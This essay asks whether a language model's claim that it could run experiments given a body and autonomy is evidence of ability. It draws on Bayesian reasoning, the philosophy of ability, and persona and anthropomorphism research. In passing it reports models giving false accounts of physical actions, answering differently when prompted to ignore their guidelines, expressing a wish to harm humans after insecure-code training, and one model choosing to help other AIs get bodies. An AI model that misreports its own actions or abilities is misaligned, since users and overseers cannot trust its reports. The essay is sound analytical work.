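# When a language model says it could run experiments if it had a body and autonomy: what the statement shows about its abilities

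## The statement and how it could count as evidence

Language models such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are neural networks that developers train first to predict text and then to answer as an assistant. When a user brings up bodies or freedom, these models sometimes reply that they could do things a chat window does not allow, such as running experiments, if they had a body and permission to act on their own. Such a reply is a self-report, a statement a model makes about its own abilities, tendencies or states. Asking a model whether it could run an experiment takes seconds, while testing it takes a robot or a laboratory and someone to score the results, so it would be useful to know how far the answer can substitute for the test.

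### Recorded examples

Within days of Anthropic releasing Claude 3 in March 2024, a user named Dave Valdman asked Claude 3 Opus, the high-end version, whether it wanted a body. Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, reprinted the answer in a post titled *Does Claude Want a Body?* The model wrote that it was difficult to know whether it would want a body in the way a human or an animal does. It then wrote that physical existence could "potentially expand my capabilities" and give it new ways to learn.

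A writer for the technology site HackerNoon asked the chatbot HuggingChat what it would want to do in a human body, and published the exchange in full. HuggingChat was running an open model with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Under the heading of learning, it said that being able to "physically investigate tangible subjects or perform experiments" would help its education. The experiments took up half a sentence in a very long list that also included painting, whale watching and caring for elderly relatives. A little later, the chatbot described its answer as purely speculative.

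The best-known reply of this sort doesn't mention experiments. Belinda Agnew, a woman in tech according to My Modern Met's *Someone Asked ChatGPT What It Would Do If It Became Human*, asked ChatGPT what it would do as a human for a day. Her post about it spread from LinkedIn to the wider press in January 2026. ChatGPT answered that it would stand outside and feel the sun and the pull of gravity, cry, find the user and sit beside them, look in a mirror, and leave a note. The Tab's *ChatGPT just revealed what it would do if it were human* quotes the answer at length.

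Other conversations have produced similar replies. Psychiatric Times' *How Would ChatGPT Spend One Day as a Human?* (2025) had printed one two months earlier, with sunlight, a slow morning and a hot drink. Ralph Losey, a lawyer who teaches a class on AI, put an identical prompt to three settings of ChatGPT 5.2 and to Google's Gemini. Losey (2026) reports in *Lessons for Legal Profession from the Latest Viral Meme* that the wording changed each time, but all three ChatGPT replies included a walk, a conversation with no purpose and something done clumsily by hand. Gemini's replies were shorter, and he found them dull. One of his students, a retired military intelligence officer, thought the ChatGPT answer was meant to flatter humanity. This was an informal test by one user with a customised account, but it suggests that the reply is a stock one for that model.

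A model's reply about having a body can describe what it wants, what it would do, or what it could do. Valdman asked what a model wants, and Agnew asked what it would do. Agnew's question is about propensity, which is what a system tends to do when it has several options. The AI vendor Opper also asked about propensity when it polled six models on how they would use a robot body and independence. DeepSeek V3.2 chose to help other AIs get bodies, and Claude Opus 4.6 chose to obey humans. Neither choice is evidence of whether the model could get a robot arm to pick up a test tube.

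"I could run experiments" is a claim about capability, meaning what a system succeeds at when someone gives it a task under stated conditions. A model's interest in having a body, or its skill at describing a human day, does not establish whether the claim is true. Models do not often state the claim this directly. In the Claude 3 Opus reply, "could" expresses more a possibility than a skill, while HuggingChat took it for granted that it would perform experiments and talked about the benefits. The ability claim is easier to study than the other claims because someone can give the model the equipment and count how often it succeeds.

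### The network, the character and the agent

It is not obvious who or what "I" refers to in these replies. Developers build a language model in two phases. In the first, they train a network to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of books, web pages and code. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting text well takes more than grammar. Their example is a story in which Linda asks a former colleague for a reference without knowing that he wants the same job. To continue the story plausibly, the network has to represent what both people believe and want. After this phase, it can write lines for many speakers, real and fictional.

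The second phase selects one of them. Developers lay the text out as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, have the network write the assistant's turns, and adjust the network so that helpful and accurate turns become more likely and harmful ones less likely. This further training teaches the model to write as the assistant character, a consistent speaker with a name and manner. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a plain-language summary of the same theory, describes the user as talking to a character in a story that the AI generates. Josh Batson, who studies the inner workings of models at Anthropic, similarly told Scientific American, "The simulator writes the assistant character." Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is, and they leave open whether longer training adds something beyond the character.

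Models also do not reliably stay in the assistant character. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured how closely three open models kept to their usual assistant manner during conversations. The models stayed close to it when answering coding and how-to questions, but drifted when users made emotional disclosures or pressed them to reflect on their own workings. The study did not include questions about bodies, but asking a model what it would be with a body is closer to asking it to reflect on itself than to asking it for code.

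A character can have features that the network lacks. Marks and colleagues collect some cases of this. A Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it would deliver goods in person and that it was wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro and to have made mistakes copying numbers off the screen. These self-reports about physical action were fluent, specific and false. They show that a model can claim a body's abilities without having a body, but not how often this happens.

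A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs a scaffold, which is software that makes it an agent by giving it tools, memory and repeated turns. In a project at the MIT Media Lab, a researcher used an agent framework called OpenClaw to connect Claude Opus 4.5 to a shape display, a device whose surface changes form. The framework let the model write new display configurations in C++, compile them and run them on the hardware in real time, while the researcher communicated with it through a terminal and Telegram. The model's only instruction was to discover who it was through this physical form, and it began by creating a breathing pattern.

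That agent moved a physical object by writing code, which language models already do without a body. The same network would have produced a different record on a different machine, or with a scaffold that gave it no way to compile its code. So when a model says it could run experiments, the assistant character is speaking, but success would depend on a network, a scaffold and a machine working together, and the character may not have been writing about any of these.

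### Evidence as a likelihood ratio

A statement is evidence for a claim if it is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. Here it is the probability that a model makes the statement if it is capable, divided by the probability that it makes the statement if it is incapable. Bayes' rule then gives the effect on belief:

odds after the statement = odds before the statement × likelihood ratio

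A ratio of 1 leaves belief where it was. A ratio above 1 raises it, and a ratio below 1 lowers it.

As an invented example, suppose an observer gives a model a 30% chance of being able to run experiments, which is odds of 3 to 7, or about 0.43. If 95% of capable models and 90% of incapable ones say they could do it, the statement multiplies the odds by 95/90, or about 1.06. The odds rise to about 0.45, and the probability to about 31%. If instead 60% of capable models and 10% of incapable ones say so, the statement multiplies the odds by 6, to about 2.57, and the probability rises to 72%.

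| Illustrative case | Capable models that make the statement | Incapable models that make it | Likelihood ratio | Probability after the statement | Probability if the model does not make it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all models make the claim | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 31% | 18% |
| Mostly capable models make the claim | 60% | 10% | 6 | 72% | 16% |

Capable models claim the ability more often in the first case than in the second, yet the claim is almost no evidence of ability in the first case. The last column shows that when nearly every model makes the claim, leaving it out is stronger evidence than making it, since omission lowers the probability that the model has the ability from 30% to 18%.

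The wording of the question affects both probabilities. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, asked a small open assistant model, OLMo 2, whether it was conscious. The model denied it in 23 of 25 runs, but said yes in 19 of 25 when the prompt told it to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly. The network was the same throughout, so whether it was conscious cannot explain the change. Prompts about bodies may have a similar effect. In all the exchanges above, a person raised the subject first, and most of those people asked the model to imagine having a body. A prompt that invites the statement can push the probability of the statement towards 100% for capable and incapable models alike, and the ratio of the two probabilities then falls towards 1.

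Šekrst sets two conditions for accepting what a machine says about itself. The reference condition is that the "I" in the report must refer to the system that produces it. When she asked the same OLMo model to write a diary entry as itself, 24 of 25 entries described a human life, with walks by a river, birdsong and a jog through the park. If "I could run experiments" has the same origin as those entries, it describes what a person with hands could do. The causation condition is that the report must depend on the state it reports. A person's remark that it is raining is evidence of rain because the rain is part of why they said it. If a model's ability has no connection with what it says, the model is equally likely to make the statement whether or not it has the ability, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

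Her experiments concern consciousness, and the models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, far fewer than the systems people now use. She says nobody has tested whether a leading assistant would write the human diary. But her argument also applies to statements about ability. A denial that comes from training is no better as evidence than an affirmation that comes from training, so a model's statement that "as a language model, I cannot do anything physical" deserves as much suspicion as a claim that it could run a laboratory.

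The causation condition is somewhat stricter than it needs to be for capability. A developer who has connected a model to laboratory equipment, and knows that the setup works, might write training dialogues in which the assistant describes the laboratory work correctly. The statement would then be correlated with the ability because the developer knew about the ability, and the ratio could be well above 1 even though the model never examined itself. Causation is necessary for introspection, however. *Don't Ask* (2026) cites a definition by Comsa and Shanahan under which a report is introspective only if the state it describes causes it. Models' statements could therefore be informative even if models do not introspect.

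Researchers can't measure the ratio for claims of consciousness, because there is no agreed test that would sort conscious models from the rest. In Scientific American's *If a Chatbot Tells You It Is Conscious, Should You Believe It?*, the director of the Center for the Future Mind holds that chatbots' claims of consciousness "say nothing, one way or the other", which amounts to a ratio of 1. Without a test, she has to argue this from how the systems learn. The ability to run experiments is testable, so researchers could ask many models the same question, set them all the same laboratory task, and compare the answers of the models that succeeded with those of the models that failed.

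Quoted conversations cannot replace that comparison. Derek Bowman, a reader of Daily Nous, commented on the post that a single output, with no others to compare it with, is no reason to take a chatbot at face value. He had a point, and people also share the replies that surprise them, so the quoted ones may not be typical. Losey prompted ChatGPT repeatedly and found that it returns to the same themes, but this helps less than it seems to, because a model can repeat a false claim as steadily as a true one. The quoted replies do hint that incapable models may make the claim too. HuggingChat, a 30-billion-parameter chat model with no equipment attached, readily brought up experiments when someone offered it an imaginary body. Nobody tested whether it could have carried one out, and it would be surprising if it could. If models like that make the claim about as often as far stronger ones do,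 the first row of the table is the more accurate description.

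## What "could, if given a body and autonomy" means

Researchers who want to compare what models say with how they perform need a definite claim to check, and "I could run experiments if I had a body and autonomy" can mean many things. A listener who takes it as a sign of ability is relying on an argument with four premises:

1. The model says that it could run experiments if it had a body and autonomy.
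2. What the model says about itself tracks facts about itself.
3. Those facts include abilities that the model has never exercised.
4. The body and the autonomy would supply only the opportunity to run experiments, not the ability.

The conclusion is that the model already has the ability and lacks only equipment and permission. Anyone can check premise 1 against a transcript. Premises 2 and 3 are empirical, and the evidence comes from experiments that compare models' predictions of their own performance or behaviour with the measured results. Premise 4 depends on what the words mean and on what the equipment does. If premise 4 is false, even a model with perfect self-knowledge could make the statement truthfully and still be unable to run experiments.

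### Ability and opportunity

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010; major revision 2025) uses a tennis player to explain the difference between having an ability and being in a position to use it. A trained player standing at the service line with a racket and a ball has the specific ability to serve, because nothing prevents her from serving. An equally good player who is miles from a court and has no racket lacks that specific ability. She still has the general ability, since she has trained and has served many times before, but she lacks the opportunity to use it. The philosopher J. L. Austin similarly distinguished general abilities, opportunities to exercise them and particular exercises of them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to John Langshaw Austin*.

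In the four-premise argument, the model is like a tennis player without a court. Nobody disputes that a model in a chat window lacks the specific ability to run a physical experiment. The dispute is about whether it has the general ability, and where that ability would come from. Some philosophers separate narrow abilities, which depend only on a thing's internal makeup, from wide abilities, which also depend on its surroundings. Two identical copies of a network have the same narrow abilities even if only one is connected to a robot. Premise 4 amounts to the claim that running experiments is a narrow ability of the network.

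"I could run experiments if I had a body" has two possible meanings, and its grammar doesn't settle which one applies. It could work like "There is soup in the fridge if you are hungry," where the soup is there whether or not you are hungry. The statement would then mean that the model already has the ability. Or it could work like "The soup will boil if you heat it," where the heat makes the soup boil. The statement would then mean only that a body would give the model the ability.

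An influential theory of "can", which goes back to David Lewis and Angelika Kratzer, explains why both readings are available. It holds that saying someone can do something means that it is possible given certain facts, and that context determines which facts. If a thief has taken Jane's bike, she can ride a bike given her balance and training, but not given the theft. For a language model, the important choice is whether to hold the network's training fixed. The claim that it could run experiments is much bolder if only the equipment around the network changes than if developers can also retrain it for the new body.

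### Succeeding if one tries

Austin opened his 1956 lecture "Ifs and Cans" with the question "Are cans constitutionally iffy?", which Chopra (2020), in *Desire and Capacity*, quotes. He was asking whether a statement about what someone can do always has an "if" hidden in it. (Austin's *Philosophical Papers* (1961) reprints the lecture.) The best-known theory that answers yes is the conditional analysis of ability:

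S has the ability to do A if and only if S would do A if S tried to do A.

The conditional analysis adds a second condition to the model's statement, so that it means the model would run the experiment if it had a body and autonomy and if it tried. This reading is attractive because someone could test it by supplying the equipment, getting the model to try, and watching what happens.

The analysis has well-known counterexamples, however. A good golfer who tries an easy putt and misses surely has the ability to make putts like that one, yet it is false that she would have made it if she had tried. A defender can reply that the analysis is only about specific ability, which she lacked on that stroke. The philosopher Anthony Kenny gave the opposite example of a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once and can't do it again. A single experiment therefore doesn't show whether a model has the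 ability, whether the experiment succeeds or fails.

Keith Lehrer's 1968 counterexample is more damaging. A man has a pathological aversion to the small red sugar balls in a bowl of candy, perhaps because they remind him of blood. If he chose to take one, he would, so the conditional is true of him. But he can't bring himself to choose one, so he is unable to take one.

One reply to Lehrer's example is that the conditional analysis is right about non-psychological ability and that the man's problem is psychological. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the ordinary notion of ability covers both psychological and non-psychological ability. Donald Davidson replaced trying with having desires and beliefs that would make the action reasonable, but the man's aversion also stops him from having the desire. Mandelkern and colleagues proposed in 2017 that someone can do A if an action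 is practically available to them and, if they try that action, they do A. Choosing the candy is not practically available to Lehrer's man, so the proposal gives the right answer. But it doesn't explain what makes an action available, and availability is close to the notion of ability that the analysis was meant to explain.

Other philosophers compare abilities to dispositions such as fragility. A crystal glass stuffed with packaging wouldn't break if someone struck it, but it is still fragile, because the packaging only masks the disposition. On this view, a person has an ability if they are disposed to succeed when they try, and they can still have it when something masks it. Randolph Clarke replies that if something outside my control would stop me, then in one ordinary sense I am unable to act. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, argue that the dispositional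 approach inherits some of the problems of the conditional analysis.

Jaster later defended a "success view", on which someone has an ability if they succeed in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to act. This view accounts well for the golfer and the darts player, and it is the philosophical account closest to how engineers test models, since it treats ability as something like a success rate. It leaves open which situations are relevant, and most of the disagreement about a model with an imaginary body is over that question.

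### Capability in a machine learning model

The conditional analysis was a theory of human agents. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt it to language models without assuming that models have a will. An evaluator first decides which tasks to set and what counts as success. The model has the capability if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which the following holds reliably across the tasks:

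if the model's output is best explained by its being directed at the task, the model succeeds at the task.

Background conditions include the wording of the prompt, the method of choosing words from the network's probabilities, and any outside system that runs the model's code. Being "directed at the task" takes the place of trying, and the evaluator can check for it by changing the input. Suppose a model answers 57 when someone asks for 23 + 34. If it is adding, the answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when the question asks for "the sum of" the two numbers. A model told to always output 57 also gives the correct answer, but its answer won't change with the numbers. The evaluator discards outputs that fail this check and counts successes among the rest. If only a few attempts remain, the evidence is weak.

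The word "reliably" excludes luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that picks every word at random. It has a tiny chance of writing a flawless laboratory protocol, but almost no claims about its abilities are true. Recent engineering work makes the same distinction. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) requires a model's probability of solving a task to exceed a minimum, which separates stable capability from lucky guesses. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a consistent pattern across groups of similar tasks, and warns that a single failure may come from ambiguous wording or from software that misread the answer.

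Lehrer's candy case has a close counterpart in language models. Developers train assistants to refuse harmful requests, and Harding and Sharadin argue that this mostly changes how often a model tries, while leaving intact what would happen if it did. But they concede that if the training worked perfectly, so that no prompt could ever get the model to try, it would be natural to say that the ability was gone. For such cases they suggest borrowing the idea of a practically available action and giving it a measure:

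availability of an action = total probability of all the outputs that count as doing it

If no text counts as doing an action, the action's availability is zero. A text-only model therefore can't pick up a test tube, whatever the prompt, because nothing it writes counts as a grasp. Once an engineer connects a robot arm through suitable software, writing a line of code can count as grasping the tube. The connection gives the model a new action, which is more than premise 4 seems to allow. A defender of the premise can reply that the skill lies in writing the right line of code, and that the arm only gives the line an effect. Whether that reply works depends on how much the software between the code and the arm does.

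A system's propensities can also make it fail at something it is capable of. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system that assigns responsibilities to people and has a gender or age bias. It can produce the best allocation when those details are absent, so when it produces a worse one, the failure comes from the bias rather than a lack of skill. The paper introduces tests for four propensities and finds that they predict differences in performance between systems with similar capabilities. One of the four is ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on matters outside one's competence. A model with a strong tendency to do this might readily say that it could run experiments, and the statement would then be evidence of that tendency.

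A model's propensity, meaning what it tends to do, matters more when it acts alone, because no person is picking its tasks. An autonomous model with a laboratory might be able to run an experiment but spend the week rewriting its notes instead, so "it could run experiments" can be true of a model that wouldn't run them.

### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

People who audit AI systems need to know what a system could do with more access than it has now. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore distinguishes three sorts of capability. It defines them in terms of affordances, the resources and opportunities for influencing the world that a system's environment gives it.

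| Capability | What it includes | Example from Sharkey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Everything the system could do given any hypothetical set of affordances | A chatbot saved in storage could still hold a conversation if someone loaded it |
| Contextual | What the system could do right now with its current affordances | A system without internet access can't browse the web |
| Reachable | Contextual capabilities, plus what the system could do with affordances it could obtain from where it is | A model that can't add six-digit numbers could browse to a calculator |

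A model in an ordinary chat window has no contextual capability to run a physical experiment. It may have a reachable capability, because a user with a kitchen or a laboratory can follow its instructions. Sharkey and colleagues count monitors, "and the people looking at them", among the interfaces through which a system can act. The statement about a body is a claim about absolute capability, because the model doesn't have the necessary affordances and may have no way of getting them.

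By definition, new affordances never change an absolute capability, but this doesn't prove premise 4. The definition allows "any hypothetical set of affordances", which read literally includes a laboratory that does all the thinking. It also leaves open whether a particular piece of equipment is only an affordance. Sharkey and colleagues count standing prompts, scaffolding prompts and searchable databases as parts of the system itself, and they point out that adding these can give a system new abilities. A robot usually comes with instructions for the model that will operate it, so connecting one may change the system's abilities as well as what it has access to.

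### Four cases

A surgeon without an operating theatre fits premise 4 best. She has performed the operation many times, and a theatre would add nothing to her skill. Her colleagues believe her when she says she could operate because they know her record, and her confidence adds little to that evidence. Her ability may still be limited to certain conditions. If she has always worked with a full team and a particular set of instruments, she could struggle in a tent. Language models also have abilities of this sort, as when a model has written thousands of working programs but has no computer to run them on today.

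An adult who says "I could speak Finnish if I had lessons" is probably right, but can't speak Finnish yet, because the lessons would create the ability. A language model's equivalent of lessons is fine-tuning, which here means further training on data from the new body. Harding and Sharadin treat a fine-tuned network as a new model, because fine-tuning differs from ordinary training only in degree. On their view, any success after fine-tuning belongs to the new model, and the old one was wrong if it claimed to have the ability already. But they accept that if a tiny amount of fine-tuning is enough, this is indirect evidence that the original model had the ability, just as someone who spoke Finnish as a child may need only a weekend of practice.

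Written instructions are harder to classify than lessons. They don't change the network's parameters, so for Harding and Sharadin they are background conditions, and the model's capability stays the same. For Sharkey and colleagues, a new prompt can give the system a new absolute capability. The contents of the instructions matter more than how they are classified. Giving the model a list of the commands a robot accepts is like telling a surgeon which drawer holds the clamps. A prompt that contains the whole experiment, with every command in order, is much closer to doing the work for the model.

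The third case is a thermostat. An engineer wires it to a laboratory so that whenever the room falls below 20 degrees, the laboratory mixes two solutions, measures the colour and prints a report. It is now true that the thermostat could run experiments if it had this body, but all the ability is in the laboratory, which would produce the same report if a doorbell triggered it. The thermostat fails the check for directed outputs because it responds only to temperature, so its output doesn't change when someone wants the laboratory to mix two other solutions.

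Replacing parts in this way is a useful test of premise 4 for language models too. If a laboratory produces equally good experiments when a much weaker model runs it, the quality of the experiments comes mostly from the laboratory. If a model succeeds with one body and fails with another that is mechanically just as good, the first body did something for the model that the second did not. Robotics researchers have measured large differences of this kind between control interfaces, the levels at which a model commands a machine.

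The statement is about the last case, a model that has never controlled a body. It has no record like the surgeon's. It may or may not need lessons, and it may contribute a great deal or nearly nothing. It does have an enormous amount of text about experiments. Philosophers who study know-how discuss a retired ski instructor who can no longer get down a slope but can still teach skiing. Many would say that the instructor knows how to ski but has lost the ability. Others reply that the instructor keeps the ability in some sense, because the instructor would still succeed in some circumstances. The model can explain experiments as the instructor can explain skiing, but it has never physically carried one out.

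In a titration, a chemist drips one liquid into another until a colour change shows that the reaction is complete. A model that writes correct instructions has shown that it knows about titration, but not that it can spot the first lasting trace of pink through a camera and close the tap in time. The model can choose the chemicals and calculate the result in text, and has probably done so before, so for those tasks a body would supply only an opportunity. Nobody yet knows whether it could do the watching and handling, so Premise 4 could be true of some parts of an experiment and false of others. An evaluator can find out by connecting the model to the equipment without further training and counting successes. Until then, any answer is an inference from how the model does on other tasks.

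### Readings of the statement

"A body", "autonomy" and "run experiments" can each mean a wide range of things. The table orders the readings of each phrase by how much the statement claims about the model under that reading. A speaker can combine any entry in one column with any entry in the others.

| Strength of the claim | A body | Autonomy | Run experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | A person who reads the screen and carries out the steps | A few steps in a row without a new message from the user | Start a fixed procedure and record the result |
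| Weak | A laboratory with ready-made procedures from which the model selects | Hours of work, with a person approving important actions | Carry out a known procedure with new settings and deal with faults |
| Strong | A robot with a pretrained policy, a separate network that turns commands into coordinated movements | Days of work within a budget, with no approvals | Design and carry out an experiment that answers someone else's question |
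| Strongest | A robot whose motors the model commands directly | Open-ended work in which the model also chooses its goals and decides when to stop | Choose a question and produce a new finding that other scientists can confirm |

The more of the work the body does, the less the model is claiming about its own abilities, and the less a successful experiment would show about them. If a person acts as the body, the model needs no motor skill, whereas a model that controls the motors directly has to produce every movement itself, fast enough to stop a flask from falling.

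Autonomy covers how long a system acts, what it has permission to do, and which choices it makes without a person. Sharkey and colleagues describe guardrails that make a system ask before it goes online, spends money, runs code or starts new copies of itself. Removing such a guardrail gives the system more opportunities but no new skills. Autonomy also makes the task harder, because it takes away the person who was catching mistakes. Suppose an experiment has 20 steps, a model gets each one right 95% of the time, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the result. If the mistakes are independent, the model completes the experiment alone with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A supervisor who catches and repairs half of the mistakes raises this to 0.975²⁰, or about 60%. A model that does well under supervision may therefore be much less capable without it.

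More time can also help, because it allows more attempts. A model that succeeds in 2% of attempts has an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 tries (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). If "could run an experiment" means that at least one attempt would work, then nearly any system with some chance of success could run one, given enough time and material. Kenny's darts player could hit the bull in that sense. If the model can tell which attempts worked, it may be able to discard the 98 or so failures and deliver a good result. Otherwise, it has 100 results that are mostly wrong.

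"Run experiments" is also ambiguous in another way. It could mean doing something that counts as an experiment or doing the particular experiment a scientist wants, and a model might always manage the first but not the second. Another of Kenny's examples shows the difference. Given a pack of cards face down, he can pick a card that is either red or black whenever someone asks, but he can't pick a red card on request, or a black one. The strongest reading is also the hardest to score. Harding and Sharadin list new scientific discovery among the capabilities that may never have a good standard test, partly because most people can't do it themselves and nobody understands it well.

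At the weakest level in every column, the statement is close to trivial. A chatbot would satisfy it by telling a user to dip litmus paper in vinegar, asking what colour it turned, and recording the answer. Most people who have used an assistant model would already expect this, so they learn nothing new from the statement. At the strongest level in every column, the statement means that the model could operate unfamiliar machinery through its motors, work unsupervised for any length of time, and make discoveries, which would be an extraordinary claim about a human scientist.

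Evidence that a model can do original science is poor evidence that it can control a body, and vice versa. A model that makes a new discovery by directing a technician has done something remarkable, even though the technician supplied only labour. If a model instead drives a robot's motors directly to dip litmus paper, the result is remarkable as robotics but of no interest as chemistry.

The recorded replies don't show which of these readings is meant. HuggingChat was asked what it would do in a human body. If that body is only bones and muscles, HuggingChat took for granted that it could coordinate them, which is a very bold assumption for a model with no experience of movement. If the body includes a nervous system already trained to hold a pipette, the model would add little beyond deciding what to put in the pipette.

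## How a model comes to say it

The argument's second premise is that a model's statements about itself reflect facts about it. Judging that premise requires knowing roughly how a model produces them. A language model writes a reply one small piece of text at a time. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every piece that could come next, software picks one, and the network receives the lengthened text as its new input. Writing "If I had a body, I could run experiments" takes about a dozen steps, none of which requires the network to check whether the claim is true. Training may have given the network information about its own abilities that affects the probabilities, but several other things also affect them and are easier to trace.

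### Text about scientists, robots and AI

People who write that they could run an experiment if they had the equipment have usually run experiments before, so the claim is good evidence of their ability. A language model trained on such writing learns when people make the claim and how they word it. It can then write the same sentence without having that experience.

Chatbots made borrowed claims of this kind before ChatGPT. In *Robots-Dont-Cry*, Gros, Li and Yu (2022) took about 100 short exchanges from each of nine sources, most of them chatbot training datasets, and asked crowdworkers whether a machine could truthfully give each reply. They give "That movie made me cry" as an example of a reply that a machine couldn't truthfully give.

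| Source of the replies | Share that a machine could not truthfully say, according to raters |
|---|---|
| Sentences describing invented personas | About half |
| Blender, a chatbot from 2020 | About a third |
| Small talk between paid crowdworkers | About 30% |
| Reddit | About 20% |
| Conversations based on Wikipedia articles | About 14% |
| Restaurant bookings and similar tasks | Almost none |

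Blender's developers trained it on a mix that resembled several of the other sources, and unsurprisingly it made similar claims. Telling a model that it was an AI didn't remove such claims. Gros and colleagues introduced GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, as an AI assistant and gave it 40 human remarks that tended to draw them. Raters judged about 17% of its answers impossible for a machine (margin of error 8% to 25%). Models with about 1 billion parameters did no better or worse than models with about 175 billion.

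Some raters pictured a chatbot on a phone, and others pictured a futuristic humanoid robot. Raters found the replies only slightly more believable from the robot, with an average rating of 3.62 on a five-point scale against 3.48 for the chatbot. When raters gave a clear reason for a low score, the most common one was that machines can't have feelings or preferences, which a robot body wouldn't change. The raters were American crowdworkers in 2022, and fewer than half of the survey responses passed the quality checks. Current models also learn from enormous amounts of text in which people describe their own lives.

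Language models also learn from stories about machines. Anthropic's researchers report that parts of the network that respond to chatbots such as Alexa, and to computer-controlled characters in video games, are often active while an assistant talks to a user. They also cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues (2026), in which adding descriptions of AI systems behaving badly to a model's training text made the resulting assistant behave worse. Descriptions of good behaviour had the opposite effect. Science fiction has plenty of robots that acquire a body or escape their makers' control, so a model has many examples to draw on when someone asks about bodies and autonomy.

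### Role play

Murray Shanahan and co-authors proposed in 2023 that people think of a chatbot's replies as role play, in which the network produces a character's lines. Anthropic's researchers list that work among the forerunners of their persona selection model, along with writing from 2022 by Andreas and by an author called janus. If the network is playing a character, a false statement about having a body can be a line that suits the character rather than a lie or a delusion.

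A network that has only learned to predict text can produce a rudimentary assistant from the dialogue layout alone. One early recipe placed fourteen sample conversations before the user's question. At that stage, according to Anthropic's summary, the assistant is "pure roleplay". The newer theory adds that further training refines the character, but that the network is still enacting it.

Even a recent model depends on the dialogue layout. When Anthropic's researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without that layout, it treated the request as a line in a data file and wrote the rest of the file instead of a poem.

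In this theory, each training example is evidence about what the character is like. When developers reward an answer, the network becomes more likely, in other situations too, to write as the sort of person who would give that answer. This would explain why models trained to write insecure code also began to express a wish to harm humans, since someone who sabotages code may well be malicious. The theory also predicts, though this is not an established finding, that rewarding confident, willing answers to everyday requests would make the assistant more like a confident, willing person, who would tend to say yes when asked whether it could run experiments.

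When a user asks the assistant what it would do if it had a body, the answer could come from the usual assistant or from a different character. *Many Are My Names* (2026) compared the assistant with other characters using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into separate features. Many features associated with the assistant's behaviour and identity stayed active when the model role-played one of four personas in conversation, but not when it wrote characters in a story. The question about a body is closer to conversational role play, so the answer probably comes from the usual assistant imagining that it has a body, and keeps the assistant's eagerness to help.

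What a character says about itself can also differ from what the model does when playing it. *ANIMASK* (2026) turned 40 books and scripts into simulated worlds and had six models act as the characters. Interviews within the stories confirmed that the models were still playing their characters. At 3,846 decision points, the study compared the character's action with what the model produced without the character's description. This default choice suited the character about three times in four. Where the two differed, the model was more cautious than the character. A model playing a bold inventor might therefore talk boldly and then hold back when it has to choose. The models made all these decisions in text, so the results show what models tend to do, not what they are able to do.

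### Questions that take a body for granted

Answering "What would you do if you had a body?" requires supposing a body, and language models readily supply what their input takes for granted. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants and wrote the start of its private reasoning themselves, stopping after the words "my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips", the standard example of a dangerous AI goal in writing about AI takeover. The researchers find it extremely implausible that Claude's training gave it this goal. The sentence had to continue with a goal, and the model supplied the one that AIs in such writing usually have. Similarly, an answer to the question about a body has to list activities, and running experiments is an obvious one for a knowledgeable, helpful character to include.

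Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, deliberately used the effect of wording to get human-like replies from OpenAI models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations. Direct questions about inner states often produced disclaimers such as "I don't have feelings or relationships the way humans do", so they wrote some prompts as role play, reasoning that a fictional setting would allow the model to answer as a human. They also asked for a brutally honest diary entry about who the writer really was. The reply described an introvert and perfectionist who cries, breaks down and recovers. Šekrst had obtained similar human diaries from a far smaller model, and this reply shows that the tendency isn't confined to small models.

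From these replies and 2,000 ordinary ChatGPT replies, Karami and colleagues identified 17 human-like behaviours, including references to having a body and claims of rights or autonomy. Their example of the first is the phrase "I see" in an answer about blocked web requests, which is an idiom rather than a claim to have eyes. In one of the more revealing replies, about independence, a model was asked how it makes a judgement call with incomplete information. It wrote that it may seek advice from others and that it monitors the situation afterwards. That is a sensible description of how a manager works, but a chat model with no tools can't do either, because it stops running when its reply ends. The study lists the kinds of claim that models make and doesn't measure how often they make them.

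### Further training

*Multi-Turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) uses a test called AnthroBench to measure how human-like assistants sound after their further training. The test covers 14 human-like behaviours in four categories: personhood, internal states, relationship-building and physical embodiment. The last category includes claims to have a body, to move, and to see, hear, smell, taste or touch.

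They tested four systems from 2024: Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large. Another model played the user and held 960 conversations of five turns with each system, which gave 4,800 replies per system. The opening messages were designed to draw out human-like behaviour, for instance by asking what the system enjoyed as a child. Three more models judged the replies, and a behaviour counted as present if at least two of them found it. (First-person pronouns only needed counting.)

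All four systems behaved similarly. Validation (affirming the user's opinions, feelings and experiences) and first-person pronouns each appeared in more than half of every system's replies. No claim of embodiment was that common across all four. When the researchers repeated the test on GPT-4o and Mistral Large with different models playing the user, embodiment was the rarest of the four categories each time. Ibrahim and colleagues hypothesize that training on human preferences may suppress claims of having a body while encouraging relationship-building, because people like warm conversation. They leave this for others to test.

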